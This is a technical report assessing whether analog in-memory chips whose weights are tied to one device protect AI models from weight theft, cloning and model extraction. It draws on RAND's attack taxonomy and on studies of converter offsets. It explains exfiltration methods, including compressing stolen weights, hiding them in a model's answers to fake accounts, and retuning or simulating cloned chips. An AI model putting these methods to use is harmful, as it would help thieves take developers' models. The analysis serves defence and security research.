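# Whether device-bound analog AI models resist weight theft and model extraction

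## What a device-bound analog model is and who might steal it

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. During training, a program compares the network's output with the right answer on many examples, and each time adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. RAND, an American research institute, describes weights in its 2024 report on model security as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. It warns that anyone who obtains them gets the "crown jewels" of the developer's work, because they are the product of its data, algorithms and computing power.

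On an ordinary computer, a model's weights are stored in a file. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts today's largest models at roughly a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, that is a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief can copy the file exactly and run the model on any machine with suitable processors. The original stays in place, so the owner may never notice.

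Some hardware stores each model weight as a physical quantity, such as how easily a memory cell conducts electricity. A model is device-bound if those quantities work properly only on the chip where training or tuning set them. Because of this dependence on one chip, it may seem that nobody can steal such a model by copying it like a file.

### One multiplication in a crossbar

Analog in-memory computing multiplies inputs by weights inside the memory itself, using currents or charges instead of digital arithmetic. The memory is usually laid out as a crossbar, a grid of row and column wires with a memory cell at every crossing. Each cell stores a weight as its conductance, G, which measures how readily current flows through the cell.

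To use the grid, a circuit applies one input to each row as a voltage, V. By Ohm's law, the cell where row i meets column j passes a current of G_ij times V_i. All the cells in a column feed the same wire, and currents that meet in a wire add up. So column j carries

I_j = Σ_i G_ij V_i

and this is the weighted sum that a layer of a neural network has to compute. Take a grid of two rows and two columns, with conductances in microsiemens (µS):

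| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, input 0.2 V | 10 µS | 40 µS |
| Row 2, input 0.1 V | 30 µS | 20 µS |

Column 1 carries 10 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.1 = 5 microamperes (µA). Column 2 carries 40 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.1 = 10 µA. The four multiplications and two additions happen at once, and no weight moves from a memory to a processor. Moving weights takes up much of the time and energy in a conventional machine, which is why engineers use analog hardware.

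An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at the end of each column then turns the current into a number. A 4-bit ADC can distinguish 16 levels. If it counts in steps of 1 µA, it reads column 1 as 5 and column 2 as 10. It would also read 10.4 µA as 10, so the conversion loses some precision.

Real chips work on the same principle but are more complicated. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip from IBM and the memory maker Micron that stores weights in flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives. Each cell holds one of 16 conductances. Because a weight can be negative but a conductance cannot, the chip spreads each weight over two rows and two columns and subtracts one column's result from the other's. Each converter measures a column's current by counting how many times the current fills a small capacitor. One block of the chip applies 131,072 weights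 to 512 inputs in as little as 360 nanoseconds.

### Mortal computation

Real cells miss their target conductances, unlike the 40 µS cell in the example. The errors differ from chip to chip because chips made to the same design still vary slightly, which engineers call device variation. Because of these errors, this report distinguishes the programmed weights, which are the values someone meant to write into the cells, from the effective weights, which are the values the chip actually computes with.

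Suppose that on chip A the 40 µS cell comes out at 43. Column 2 now carries 10.6 µA and the converter reads 11, which is wrong. Training on the chip itself can correct for this, say by lowering the cell beneath it from 20 to 14. The column is back at 43 × 0.2 + 14 × 0.1 = 10 µA. Now write the corrected settings, 40 and 14, into chip B, whose cells happen to be accurate. Column 2 carries 9.4 µA and the converter reads 9. The correction that repaired chip A has broken chip B. (This repair works for one pair of inputs only. Real training looks for settings that do well over many inputs, across all the cells together.)

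The neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton named this situation "mortal computation" in a 2022 paper on a learning method called the forward-forward algorithm. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes his definition: learning that uses unknown quirks of the hardware produces parameter values that are "only useful for that specific hardware instance, so the computation they perform is mortal". The computation is lost when the hardware fails. Digital computation is immortal in Hinton's sense because the same weights run on any other copy of the machine.

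*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (Ororbia, Mali and colleagues, 2024) explains that mortal models are appealing because letting the physics of the hardware do the computing saves a lot of energy, but that physics varies between devices because of unavoidable manufacturing differences. A learning algorithm can compensate for these differences, which ties the network to the device it was trained on.

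The survey *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, November 2026) says that one cannot simply train a network once and copy its weights from one analog chip to another. The model needs training, or at least fine-tuning, on the system that will run it, and it may need recalibration later because the stored values can drift. The passage is about accuracy, and the inference that the same effect stops thieves needs separate evidence.

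Kleiner, writing about consciousness, points out that Hinton's text allows two readings, which have different implications for theft. On the modest reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that an outside programmer does not fully know. On the bolder one, it goes beyond some of the limits of ordinary computation. If the modest reading is right, a thief lacks only knowledge of the computation, which measurement could in principle provide. The bolder reading would make the obstacle much harder to overcome, though Kleiner notes that nobody yet has a constructive definition of such a computation.

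### What exists by late 2026

The IBM and Micron chip, which holds about 24 million weights, is the newest large demonstration with published measurements. Narayanan and colleagues loaded it with an image-recognition network of 11 million weights, running the multiplications on the chip and the remaining operations in software. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this setup classified 95.96% of images correctly, compared with 96.39% for the same network entirely in software. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it scored 76.57%, compared with 79.8% in software. The chip's errors were about what one would expect from a digital chip whose weights have between 3 and 4 bits of precision.

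An earlier chip held more weights than this one. Narayanan and colleagues list it for comparison: a 2022 chip that stored 76 million weights, also in flash memory, and ran a program for detecting body poses in images. That count is consistent with the ceiling Wright and colleagues give for programmable crossbars, which is about a million weights in a single array and under a hundred million on a chip.

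A trillion-weight model is therefore more than 12,000 times too big for the highest-capacity chip here, and about 90,000 times bigger than the network that ran on the newest one. The gap may narrow. The IBM and Micron design is new in its density, 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, a trillion weights would cover about 0.2 square metres, or roughly three standard silicon wafers. This estimate leaves out the wiring between chips and all the work that crossbars do not do, and nobody has built such a system.

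Companies are selling or preparing smaller products:

- TetraMem, a Silicon Valley firm, has manufactured its MLX200 chip and put it through first tests, according to Evertiq's *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone* (2026), with audio, wearables and always-on sensors as the intended uses. Its successor, the MLX300, has room for up to 64 million 4-bit weights, as Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, reports. That is the company's figure for a finished design and not a measurement.
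- Mythic builds analog processors out of flash cells. Its chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, told Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, that the analog part is "a matrix multiplier at the moment". By his estimate this covers 95% of the problem, and a digital partner chip has to handle the rest.
- POLYN sells a tiny chip that detects whether someone is speaking. It runs on about 34 millionths of a watt and has no converters at all, by the company's account in Oliver (2025), in *POLYN Technology Announces First Silicon-Implemented NASP Chip*.

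Only small language models have run on analog hardware, and other work remains at the proposal stage. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a demonstration of ALBERT, a compact language model that predates today's chatbots, on a 14-nanometre analog chip. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) proposes a way to adapt existing language models to analog chips without retraining the whole model.

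This report does not cover two kinds of chip that appear in the same news coverage. The AX100, from the Chinese firm Anatrix, solves matrix equations in under 100 nanoseconds, according to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip*, but it does not store a trained model. The HC1, from the startup Taalas, which Wright and colleagues discuss, has an 8-billion-weight language model wired permanently into the silicon, but the chip is digital, so every unit computes with the same weights and the model is not device-bound.

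Most of the analog chips above are weakly device-bound at best. The IBM and Micron network existed in software before anyone wrote it into flash, and POLYN's tools convert digital networks that are already trained. In 2024 Ororbia and colleagues reported that the best results came from training digitally, transferring the weights to the analog device, and perhaps tuning them a little afterwards. A large model that learned everything on its own analog chip does not yet exist, so evidence about stealing one has to come from small chips, simulations and digital models.

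### What a thief may want, and who the thief may be

"Stealing a model" can mean three things. A thief may want the parameters, or weights, to study them, alter them or run any number of copies. Taking them from a file or from the hardware is called weight theft. Or the thief may want only the behaviour, which means a system that gives the same answers even if its parameters differ. Using a model's inputs and outputs to reproduce its behaviour, or even to recover its parameters, is called model extraction. One form of it is distillation, in which the thief trains a second model to reproduce the first one's answers. Finally, the thief may want only a working machine to use.

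The distinction hardly matters for a digital model, because anyone who has the weight file and the computers and software to run it also has the other two. With a device-bound model, a thief can get one without the others. A complete list of conductances may be useless on every other chip. Someone who steals the device gets the behaviour without seeing any of the weights. Someone can also run a good imitation on an ordinary computer without having the device or its weights.

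The RAND study is the usual starting point for identifying who might steal a model. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which lists 38 distinct attack methods and attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. The methods range from talking an employee into a mistake to a military takeover, according to RAND's May 2024 newsletter. The study covers model weights in general. For an analog chip, how close the attacker can get to it matters most, and five cases cover the range.

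A remote intruder breaks into the developer's network and can copy files and perhaps send commands to the chip, but cannot touch it. An insider is an employee or contractor with legitimate access, who may be able to reach training records, calibration data and test equipment. A paying user can only send questions and receive answers.

Someone who has captured a device has time to measure the chip, open it and, if necessary, destroy it. This is the easiest position to reach with today's analog products, because they are meant for wearables and household devices and a thief can buy one. The last attacker is a state that can seize a site and take the machines, the paperwork and possibly the staff at once.

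### The security claim

The claim is at its strongest for a chip that did all of its learning itself, with no digital copy at any stage. The argument then goes like this:

1. The weights came into being as physical quantities in the cells, so there has never been a file to copy.
2. Training fitted those quantities to the errors of one chip, and every other chip of the same design has different errors.
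3. A thief who manages to read every cell therefore has numbers that compute the wrong thing anywhere else. Writing them into a second chip, which is known as cloning, produces a broken model.
4. The thief cannot manufacture a matching chip either. The errors are accidents of production, and the original maker could not repeat them on purpose.
5. That leaves carrying off the device, which yields one working copy and leaves an obvious gap where it used to stand.

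If every step holds, a remote intruder finds nothing worth downloading and an insider has nothing to leak. Someone who captures a device can't copy it, however long they spend measuring it. A state that seizes the building gets the machines inside but no way to make more. A paying user can collect answers, but on the strongest version of the claim, no number of answers is enough to produce a second working chip.

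## How firmly chip differences tie weights to one device

The security claim assumes that weights fitted to one chip fail on every other chip of the same design. Chips do differ, but only lasting errors unique to one chip can tie a model to it. Other errors are common to the whole design or change every time someone writes the weights.

### Where the errors come from

A chip writes a cell by adjusting its conductance, reading the result and adjusting again until the value is close to the target. The remaining gap is the programming error. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) report in *Analog Foundation Models* that this is the largest error on a 64-core IBM chip made of phase-change memory, whose cells conduct better when they are more crystalline. Differences between the cells contribute little, because the repeated adjustment mostly corrects for them. If so, writing the same weights into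 the same chip twice should produce two different sets of errors.

Conductances drift after the cells are written, and in phase-change cells they fall over time. A single correction factor repairs the part of the fall that is common to a whole array, but the rest varies from cell to cell. Drift makes a thief's measurements go out of date, but it also degrades the original model, so the owner has to correct for it or rewrite the cells.

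Readings also fluctuate from moment to moment. This noise cannot bind a model to a chip, because it changes with every reading and a thief can average it away by measuring repeatedly. *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks* (Semenova, Porte and colleagues, 2019) calculates how such noise spreads through a network with 200 neurons per hidden layer. Independent noise in single neurons mostly cancelled out, but noise that hit a whole layer at once did not. The paper studies momentary noise in simplified neurons, but independent fixed errors should partly cancel in the same way. An error in a part shared by many cells should therefore do more damage than equally large errors scattered over the cells.

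Small transistor mismatches in the shared analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at the end of a column shift the current levels at which it steps from one number to the next. This shift, the ADC offset, arises in manufacturing and does not change afterwards, so *New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) bases a defence against cloning on it. Writing the cells carefully can reduce their errors but does not change the converter's offset.

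Some circuit errors are the same on every chip. In *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks*, Filippeschi, Brazzini and colleagues (2026) measured a 16 by 16 array of cells that store charge much as flash does. When they switched on two neighbouring rows together, the column current was smaller than the sum of the rows' separate currents, so a cell's effective weight depends on whether its neighbours are on. The interference was worst between the closest rows, and a circuit simulation without any mismatch between devices gave the same pattern. Since the layout causes the interference, a thief's chip of the same design will have it too.

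### From a shared file to weights learned on the chip

How tightly a model is bound also depends on how its weights got onto the chip. There are roughly three grades.

The tie is weakest when the manufacturer trains one master file and programs it into every chip. Each chip adds its own errors but must still work acceptably for the product to sell. A thief who has the file and some blank chips can therefore program them just as the manufacturer does.

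In the middle grade, the manufacturer tunes the master file to each chip, and the original file survives. In *Edge AI without Compromise* (2021), researchers did this on a real chip by measuring the outputs of one layer, retraining the remaining layers in software to suit those outputs, and then moving on to the next layer. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.99%, a gain small enough to suggest that the network was already usable before tuning. The circuit board in *OpenMENA* (2025) needs even less work, because it can compensate for errors in writing the weights by retraining only later parameters such as biases, the constants that a network adds after each multiplication.

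Weights would be tied most tightly to one device if they were learned on a chip whose physics nobody has fully modelled. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) came closest to this in *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training*. They trained LeNet, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, on a real analog chip and reached 97.73% accuracy, compared with 98.7% in software. The crossbars did the multiplications, but a digital processor calculated the corrections and kept a high-precision copy of every weight, which could be stolen at any point during training.

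Wu and colleagues then simulated moving the networks to other chips by adding random programming errors to the weights. LeNet lost almost no accuracy. The same was true of ResNet-18, a larger image network that they had trained in simulation, while VGG-8 lost less than 2%. Networks trained in ordinary software lost far more. Training with hardware errors had made the networks tolerant of errors in general, and so easier to move between chips. However, the simulation did not give the new chips different converter offsets, and the team understood its hardware well enough for a simulator to reproduce the chip's training curve. On-chip training therefore doesn't necessarily tie a model to one chip, but this experiment doesn't show what happens when the physics is unknown.

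### The cloning study of 2020

Huang and colleagues tried to make cloning fail. They assumed a thief who can read every cell accurately and write the values accurately into a second chip, so that the two chips differ only in their converters.

They simulated the circuit in a 40-nanometre process from the manufacturer TSMC, without building a physical chip, to find out how much converter offsets vary. They then gave each simulated chip its own random set of offsets and ran VGG-8, an eight-layer network, on these chips to classify the CIFAR-10 photographs. In software, the network classified about 92% of the photographs correctly.

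To tune the network to one chip, they ran training images through that chip's offsets, calculated the corrections in software and wrote the new weights back. One or two passes through 50,000 images were typically enough. Accuracy on that chip was about 91%, and repeated trials gave similar results. When they put the same weights on chips with other offsets, accuracy fell to between 40% and 70%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

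This result depended on Huang and colleagues choosing a successive-approximation converter, which they picked because it distorts results more than a flash converter (unrelated to flash memory). A 5-bit flash converter has 31 separate comparators, and their errors partly cancel. A successive-approximation converter reuses a single comparator, so all of its levels shift in the same direction. Huang and colleagues also picked transistors small enough to mismatch badly but large enough for tuning to repair the damage. A manufacturer who only wanted an accurate chip would choose a less distorting converter and larger transistors.

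Tuning does not stop a thief who buys a device and collects its answers, so the study added a key-based shuffle. The manufacturer stores the weights of one layer in scrambled order. A small extra memory holds the key, which rearranges the previous layer's outputs to match. An authorized user downloads the key when switching the device on, and the key is lost when the power goes off. With a random key, accuracy dropped below 20%.

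The extra memory takes up space. For 2-bit weights, shuffling every layer would add about half to the chip's area, so they recommended shuffling a single early layer, and only the two most significant bits of each weight. They also worked out how likely a thief is to guess the key. The chance of getting at least n of N positions right is at most

C(N, n) × (N − n)! / N!

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n positions out of N. This simplifies to 1/n!. A key with half its positions right already gives back too much accuracy, but for a layer with 128 channels the chance of guessing 64 of them is below one in 10⁸⁹. The bound only covers blind guessing, and a thief may have better methods. The shuffle is also a separate defence from device binding, since it does not depend on the chip's errors.

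In a follow-up, *Mitigating Adversarial Attack for Compute-in-Memory Accelerator Utilizing On-chip Finetune*, Huang, Jiang and Yu (2021) again adapted the weights to each chip's offsets, but studied adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly so that the network misclassifies them. These images could cut accuracy on the targeted chip to almost 0%, but they worked less well on chips with other offsets. This supports the idea that tuned chips behave differently from one another. Neither team tested this directly by copying tuned weights from one manufactured chip to another. The 40% to 70% range therefore comes from one small simulated network and a converter that the designers chose for its errors.

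### Copying the effective weights

A thief cloning a chip has to decide which numbers to copy. In an invented example, every cell on every chip misses its target by a random 5%.

Suppose the thief finds the programmed weights of chip A in a file and writes them into chip B. Chip A's effective weights are off by 5% in one random direction, and chip B's by 5% in another. Independent errors sometimes add and sometimes cancel, so the typical mismatch between the chips is

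√(5² + 5²) = 5 × √2 ≈ 7%.

If the thief instead measures chip A's effective weights and writes them into chip B, adjusting each cell until it is within 1%, the mismatch is at most 1%, however large chip A's own errors were.

The same is true of the two-cell example from the introduction, where copying chip A's settings into chip B gave a wrong answer. Copying chip A's effective values, 43 and 14 µS, gives the correct output, 43 × 0.2 + 14 × 0.1 = 10 µA.

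*Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) gives a rough idea of how much accuracy each copy would lose. It reports simulations of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text. The model scored 78.91% without noise, 77.65% with 1% noise in its weights, 73.36% with 5%, and 67.71% with 6.7%. By these figures, the careless copy would lose about 11 points and the careful one about 1. The comparison is loose because the simulation may define its noise percentages differently from the example. The researchers had also trained this model to tolerate noise, so an ordinary model would probably lose more.

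Accurate weights are not enough to clone a model if the surrounding circuits differ. The thief in Huang and colleagues' study had nearly perfect copies of the cells and still got a poor clone. But in the layout the study used to estimate costs, 16 converters, each with one comparator, serve an array of 16,384 cells, so a thief would have only roughly one offset to find for every thousand cells.

How firmly weights are tied to one chip depends on whether a thief can measure the effective weights and the converters that go with them. A chip that checks its cells while writing them contains a circuit for reading them, and Huang and colleagues warn that a thief could tap that circuit's output.

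### Retuning a bad clone

A thief whose clone scores 40% to 70% ought to be able to improve it by retraining. The manufacturer's software-trained weights also performed badly on the chip at first, and one or two passes of training fixed them. With the same data, the same procedure ought to work on the thief's chip, because it doesn't require the original chip. Huang and colleagues did not test this.

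It is less clear that a small amount of data would be enough. Their procedure used all 50,000 labelled images in the CIFAR-10 training set. The tuning in *Edge AI without Compromise* took 30 passes, and the researchers recommended measuring the whole training set, since a network tuned on a small part of it may fit that part too closely. Adjusting fewer numbers should take less data. OpenMENA does this by tuning biases. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* instead leaves the stored weights alone and trains a small set of added ones to compensate for hardware errors. In simulations with Llama models of 1 and 8 billion weights, the added weights improved predictions on text the models had not seen. Neither work started from a clone, so how much data a thief would need is still unknown.

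A thief who also has the original device may need none of the owner's data. Büchel and colleagues adapted language models to analog hardware by having each model generate text, then training a new version to reproduce the original's predictions on that text. Training on public text also worked well. For a model of more than 3 billion weights, the process took 20 billion tokens (fragments of words) and about 230 hours on 96 graphics processors. But they wanted weights that would run on any analog chip, and repairing a single clone might take much less training.

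Anyone copying the model also has to retune each clone separately. *CorrectNet* (2022) lists the need to test and measure every manufactured chip as a drawback of methods that rely on knowing the chip's errors. This is a nuisance for someone selling thousands of counterfeit devices, but it hardly matters to a thief who wants one working model.

### Simulating the original chip

Instead of using a second chip, the thief can simulate the first one in software. A program on an ordinary computer can multiply inputs by the measured effective weights and then apply the measured converter offsets. This gives up the energy savings of analog hardware but keeps the model's abilities. Huang and colleagues concede that a thief who has read out the weights could resell the model as software, though they expect it to lose accuracy because the weights suit one chip's offsets. They don't consider a thief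 who also includes the offsets in the software.

Engineers routinely simulate analog chips, but most of their simulators describe a typical chip. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (2022) describes a software model of the IBM chip that includes the rounding at every conversion and random weight errors of the measured size. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) fits its error model to measurements of hundreds of chips. The fitted distribution of errors was almost identical to the distribution in measurements held out from the fit. Such a model predicts very well how a network will run on chips of that kind. But it gives only the spread of the errors, and a thief needs the error of each cell to reproduce one particular chip.

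Filippeschi and colleagues came closer to this on their small array. They modelled the interference between rows and the voltage drop along the columns, and calibrated the model on the real chip. This let them work out the effective weights about twice as precisely as with the textbook formula. Their work also shows how a model can omit physical effects. The standard software for extracting stray electrical effects from a layout wrongly assumed that a metal layer shielded the cells from certain wires, so they needed a separate physical simulation to find out how strong the coupling was.

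This effect partly supports the strongest form of the claim, since a thief could overlook it. But these researchers found it and added it to their model. Their difficulty was one of measurement and effort, which fits the modest reading of mortal computation. None of these studies tried to simulate a full-sized chip exactly, which would be much harder than simulating an array of 256 cells.

### Designers are trying to remove the binding

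Chip designers have a commercial reason to get rid of device binding. Training each unit individually before it ships is expensive, and customers want to load the models they already have. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) compared ways to prepare a network in software so that it stays accurate when moved to analog cells. Ordinary training with 32-bit numbers did worst. Training with 4-bit weights helped, but accuracy still fell by more than 1%.

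Büchel and colleagues brought this approach to language models. Because the noise varies from chip to chip, they wanted one set of weights that would tolerate all of it. At every training step they added new random errors to the weights, typically 2% to 3% of the largest weight in each channel, so the network could not come to rely on any particular set of errors. They also clipped unusually large weights.

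The tests used simulated noise based on the IBM chip. Phi-3-mini, a small language model from Microsoft, averaged 70.03% over nine benchmarks without noise and 62.02% with it. The specially trained version averaged 66.22% with noise. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, noise cut the ordinary model's score from 79.91% to 58.48%, while the trained version scored 71.35% with noise. The trained version scored similarly on most of the tests across ten random draws of the noise, so one file should run about equally well on many chips.

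*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* describes a method that avoids even retraining. A few very large weights normally force a chip to fit all the others into a small part of its range, where errors reduce accuracy more. The method evens out the weights' sizes by mixing them mathematically before writing them to the chip, and a digital circuit undoes the mixing after the multiplication. In exact arithmetic, the network's function is unchanged.

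Preparation that uses no measurements of the individual chip raised the score of Microsoft's 14-billion-weight Phi-4 from 27.0% to 72.2% on simulated resistive memory with 6-bit converters, one day after programming. The model scores 74.4% in ordinary software. Smaller language models recovered less. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that earlier studies of large models covered only 1 to 3 billion weights, so the approach has moved to bigger models quickly.

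Some evidence from real hardware supports this. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary language models, which generate one word at a time, with diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over several rounds. They ran part of their tests on a cluster of 16 analog flash chips. The diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise.

These methods might do worse on a chip like the one Huang and colleagues designed, in which each converter has its own fixed offset. The language-model simulations mostly used random weight errors and limited converter precision, and did not give each chip a lasting set of offsets. A manufacturer that wanted to tie weights to one chip could therefore probably still do so, with some loss of accuracy and more testing.

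A manufacturer that adopts noise-tolerant weights loses most of the binding between weights and device. Büchel and colleagues found that their models also run on ordinary digital hardware after simple rounding to 4 bits. Phi-3-mini then averaged 66.64%, slightly better than with the analog noise, so a thief who steals these weights does not need an analog chip.

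## What intruders and insiders can still copy

A thief can steal a weights file without going near the chip. For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted 38 attack methods into nine categories. Many of these methods begin with an ordinary break-in, for example through a guessed password or outdated software. Attackers have used the vast majority of them against real organizations, though usually to steal something other than an AI model.

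RAND also divides attackers into five classes by their people, time and money. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up, use the same classes:

| Class | Attackers | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
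| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but more access | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | 100 specialists with state backing | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with state backing | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Five security levels match these classes, so a company at level 3 can probably stop attackers of class 3 and below. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. Level 2 consists mostly of sound industry practice and does not account for insiders, so a company that follows that practice everywhere can still lose its weights to an employee.

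### Getting a large file out

Size gives large models some natural protection, because big transfers take time and someone may notice them. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which take 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days, to send at 10 megabits a second. A sixteenth of a terabyte takes about 14 hours.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested whether a thief could shrink a model that much. Developers also compress models, but theirs have to run quickly, and quality usually drops beyond about fourfold compression. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later by training. Their method splits the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the nearest entry in a short list of typical groups. It then encodes the remaining error in the same way, up to four times.

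The main test compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After repair training on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used to train the original, the compressed model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The original scored 56.5%. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so the ability came from the stolen weights and not from the repair.

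Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The ratio is smaller still for a model stored at one byte per weight, which is already half the size of a 16-bit version. At 1.15 bits per weight, a trillion-weight model would take about 32 hours to send, rather than 14 hours.

Their larger claims have less support. Qwen2-7B's score dropped from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per weight, though it got only 50 million tokens of repair training. They also suggest that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold, but they measured only how closely its compressed weights matched the originals and did not test its answers.

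They then estimated how long a theft would take if the owner inspected all outgoing traffic. The intruder is already inside the server and can read the weights, but has to hide them in the model's normal answers to fake accounts. The time in days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. They assume a model of 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, 200,000 accounts and a tenth of the output. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, the formula gives 6,000 days without compression and about 188 days with 32-fold compression. At a 0.1% risk of detection per day, the chance of finishing unnoticed rises from about 0.2% to 83%. If each account also receives one image a day, the theft takes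 about 118 days uncompressed and less than 4 compressed. All of these inputs are rough guesses, but they show how much a defence based on slow transfers depends on the size of the file.

Today's analog models are too small to benefit from that defence. At 4 bits per weight, copying the 11-million-weight network on the IBM and Micron chip over the same 10-megabit connection would take under 5 seconds. Copying enough weights to fill TetraMem's planned MLX300 would take about 26 seconds.

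The repair result may matter more for device binding than the compression, because it suggests that a thief holding badly distorted weights can recover most of a model's ability with a tiny fraction of the original training. Moving weights to the wrong chip also distorts them, but converter offsets cause different errors from compression, and Brown and colleagues worked only with digital models.

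### Which attacks lose their target

RAND did not consider analog hardware, so judging how device binding affects each of its categories takes some inference. Suppose a model exists only as conductances in one chip, with no digital copy.

| RAND's category (number of methods) | What the attacker can still reach |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code (4) | Code, data and measurements, and perhaps the chip's controls |
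| Compromising existing credentials (4) | The same |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | The same |
| Bypassing the security system (3) | The same |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | The same for three methods; model extraction and distillation work from the model's answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Wiretaps and attacks on isolated networks find no weights file, but the chip may leak through side channels |
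| Unauthorized physical access (7) | The chip itself |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Designs and test data held by suppliers |
| Human intelligence (5) | What employees know and can get into |

By this count, 20 of the 38 methods no longer have a weights file to target: the 15 in the first four categories, three of the AI-specific ones, and two of those for getting into data or networks. This is a large gain for the defender, but only if no such file exists.

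Files tend to get copied, and RAND lists theft of the extra copies as a separate attack method. These include backups, checkpoints left over from training, and a researcher's temporary copy that nobody deleted. As an example from outside AI, RAND cites a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee whose stolen laptop held personal records on 17.5 million people.

The owner of a device-bound model has unusually strong reasons to keep a copy: to recover from a hardware failure and to restore conductances that have drifted. Even RAND's most basic security level includes backup and recovery tools. An owner who keeps no copy gets the full benefit of binding but could lose the model in a single hardware failure.

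If a file has to exist, the owner can at least mark it. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit record of time and origin in a single layer of a model, and hiding it took a tenth of a second. The mark survived a short period of further training. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it, or whether it would survive programming into analog cells. Such a mark only helps trace a theft after it has happened.

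### What each grade of binding leaves behind

When a manufacturer programs every chip from one master file, a thief who steals that file only has to buy hardware to run it on.

If the manufacturer also tunes each chip, an insider who takes the master file and the tuning data can repeat the tuning on another chip with a short round of training. If the company keeps calibration tables of each chip's measured errors, those tables may also supply the converter offsets needed to imitate the original chip in software.

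Such a table can be very small. At Huang and colleagues' ratio of about one converter per thousand cells, a chip with 76 million cells would have roughly 74,000 offsets. At one byte each, they would fit easily in an email, so a limit on large transfers would not catch them. The table may leave out other errors, though, which would make the software copy less accurate.

Developers may also have a simulator for testing changes before applying them to the hardware. A simulator of a typical chip only helps a thief train new weights. But a simulator matched cell by cell to one particular chip is, together with its data, a digital copy of the model. Anyone assessing a company's claim that its model has no digital copy should therefore ask how the company tests the model.

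With the strongest binding, the chip learned everything itself and nobody recorded its weights or errors. Intruders and insiders can still copy the training data, code, settings, logs and design files. The design files would help a well-funded thief order more chips, but they contain no information about the original chip's random errors.

If a digital processor calculates the corrections during on-chip training, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment, anyone with the starting weights and a complete log of those corrections could add them up to get the programmed weights. For a large model, the log would be many times bigger than the model, so a developer would probably not keep it. But someone might keep the log for a network with a few thousand weights without considering that it could be used to steal them.

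If none of this yields the weights, the thief has to train a model from scratch, which requires the data, the algorithms and the computing power. For a large model, the computing power is expensive. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both digital models. Nobody has published a comparable figure for a large analog model because no such model exists. The small networks that analog chips run today should cost very little to retrain, so the training data may be worth more to a thief than the weights.

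The new model would have different weights from the original, but that hardly matters to a thief who only wants its behaviour.

Commercial needs also limit how well binding can protect a model from this kind of rebuilding. A model that nobody could produce twice would be much safer, but it would be a poor basis for a business. A company that sells thousands of device-bound units needs a procedure that produces a working model on every new chip, preferably without expert supervision. Anyone who steals that procedure, along with its data and some blank chips, can also produce working models.

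### The insider's advantage

The strongest argument for device binding is that it prevents the kind of theft that is cheapest, hardest to detect and easiest to scale. RAND notes that at least one of the most capable models of its time has already leaked irreversibly. If only the training recipe can leak, the thief needs another chip and another round of training for each new copy. This might be enough to stop a casual leak from spreading to thousands of people.

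Binding also fits what RAND recommends for digital models. At level 3, employees reach the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult, and level 4 adds hardware-enforced limits on the output rate. An analog chip that can return answers but cannot output its stored values would do both by design. Strong binding could therefore make stealing the weights much harder for a remote intruder, even one with a large budget.

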